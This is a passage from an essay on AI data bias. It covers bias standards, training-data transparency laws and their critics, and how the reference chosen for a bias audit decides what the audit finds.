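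Görge and colleagues note that the technical report TR 24027 defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats people, groups or objects. By this definition, bias needn't be unfair. A program that recommends breast screening to more women than men is biased, but few people would object. The report defines data bias as properties of data that, if unaddressed, make a system perform better for some groups than others. This definition fits a shortage of pictures of dark skin, but it fits shared prejudice less well, since a model can reproduce prejudiced labels equally accurately for every group.

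ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, covers how to treat bias in a system from first plans to disposal. Its topics include identifying the people affected, setting acceptance criteria, checking annotations and adjusting data. It describes its techniques as "agnostic of context", so each organisation still has to decide which groups to compare and what gap to accept. It covers only models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, not those that write text.

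European bodies are drafting more specific standards. StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes a draft with measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) describes another, dated November 2026, whose scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording seems to let the company that makes a system, and its customers, decide which biases are unwanted, within the limits of discrimination law.

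Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act hands difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Those bodies lack the legitimacy to answer the questions themselves, and they may never finish if they wait for everyone to agree. The existing documents mostly do not address this problem. A more prescriptive standard might not be better, because requiring every model to select groups at equal rates would be harmful for a disease that really is more common in one group. But a standard could require organisations to publish the reference they choose and their reasons for it.

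There may be little time to change the drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track that skips the final vote if a draft does well in consultation, and leaves any comments for the next edition. If the bias standard takes this route, objections to its definitions won't affect the first version.

### Whether disclosure brings accountability

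Other laws require companies to tell the public about their data. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including how they acquired and cleaned the data. The EU requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" from developers of general-purpose models. These summaries are meant to help people protect their interests and hold developers responsible. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that the EU rule could be the biggest advance in transparency so far.

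Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, is much more sceptical. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Readers can't tell from this whether a particular book is included or how the data might affect one group more than another. Companies facing copyright lawsuits also have a reason to disclose little. xAI sued over the California law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. xAI lost in federal court in March 2026 and is appealing.

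Orr's main objection is that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents wouldn't explain why they are there. The program that collects web pages has to visit some before others, and research suggests that the choice of order can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. The companies don't disclose how they make these choices. Documentation also tends to present improvised decisions as an orderly plan, which makes it hard to see that they could have been different. In an earlier study based on interviews with dataset creators, Orr (2024) found that datasets reflect their makers' "personal judgments and trade-offs".

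Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, that the rules often miss their aims, and compare them to nutrition labels on food. The related abstract *Fallacies of Data Transparency* describes three gaps: the law may require disclosures that don't serve its goals, nobody may enforce them, and companies may appear to comply without changing what they do. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that the EU's template accepts broad ranges instead of exact figures, and that major developers weren't providing even those. That criticism predates August 2026, when the Commission began enforcing the rules, so compliance may have improved.

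Web filtering is a good test of Orr's argument. A summary of C4, the collection of web pages described earlier, could have mentioned its blocklist without revealing that the list removed a far larger share of pages in African American English than in white American English. Dodge and colleagues found the difference because they could examine the pages.

But this case also shows a weakness in Orr's emphasis on reasons. Google used the blocklist to remove obscene pages, and knowing that reason wouldn't have revealed the effect on dialects. The hospital software's developers likewise had plausible reasons for predicting cost. Reasons help people challenge a decision, but outsiders also need to measure its results, which requires access to the data or system. Collier could expose the St George's program because he could have the same application entered twice.

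Disclosure also needs somebody with the power to act on it. In 2020 students could see their calculated grades and their teachers' grades, and the government backed down within four days. A novelist who learns that a company used "publicly available" text has no comparable evidence. American agencies can refuse to buy a model, but the federal memorandum on neutrality doesn't require them to examine the model's training data. The EU's AI Office has more power, because the Omnibus lets it order some companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. If the office uses that power to test how filters and labels affect different groups, it could learn far more than it can from the public summaries, without publishing trade secrets.

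### Who chooses the reference

Even an auditor with complete access needs something to compare the data with. Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 300 of them women. It hired 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. Here are four competent audits of those records.

| Reference | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's original files | Every record matches | Accurate |
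| Everyone who applied | 30 percent are women in both | Representative |
| The local workforce | 47 percent are women, compared with 30 percent in the data | Women are under-represented |
| Blind relabelling by outside assessors | They would have hired 30 percent of both sexes | The labels are biased against women |

An employer that paid for only the first two audits could truthfully say that its data had passed. Article 10 narrows the choice somewhat by requiring the data to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, which suggests comparing the data with applicants rather than the whole workforce. But women may apply less often because the employer has a reputation for rejecting them. Data that perfectly matched past applicants would then preserve an effect of the discrimination.

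Blind relabelling uses the outside assessors' idea of a good candidate as its reference. If they also undervalue people who have taken time off to raise children, the new labels will repeat that judgement even with names hidden. An auditor can reduce the risk by using assessors with different backgrounds and reporting the results against each reference. Deciding which result matters requires a view about what the employer owes applicants, and rejected applicants have as much interest in that question as those who paid for the audit.
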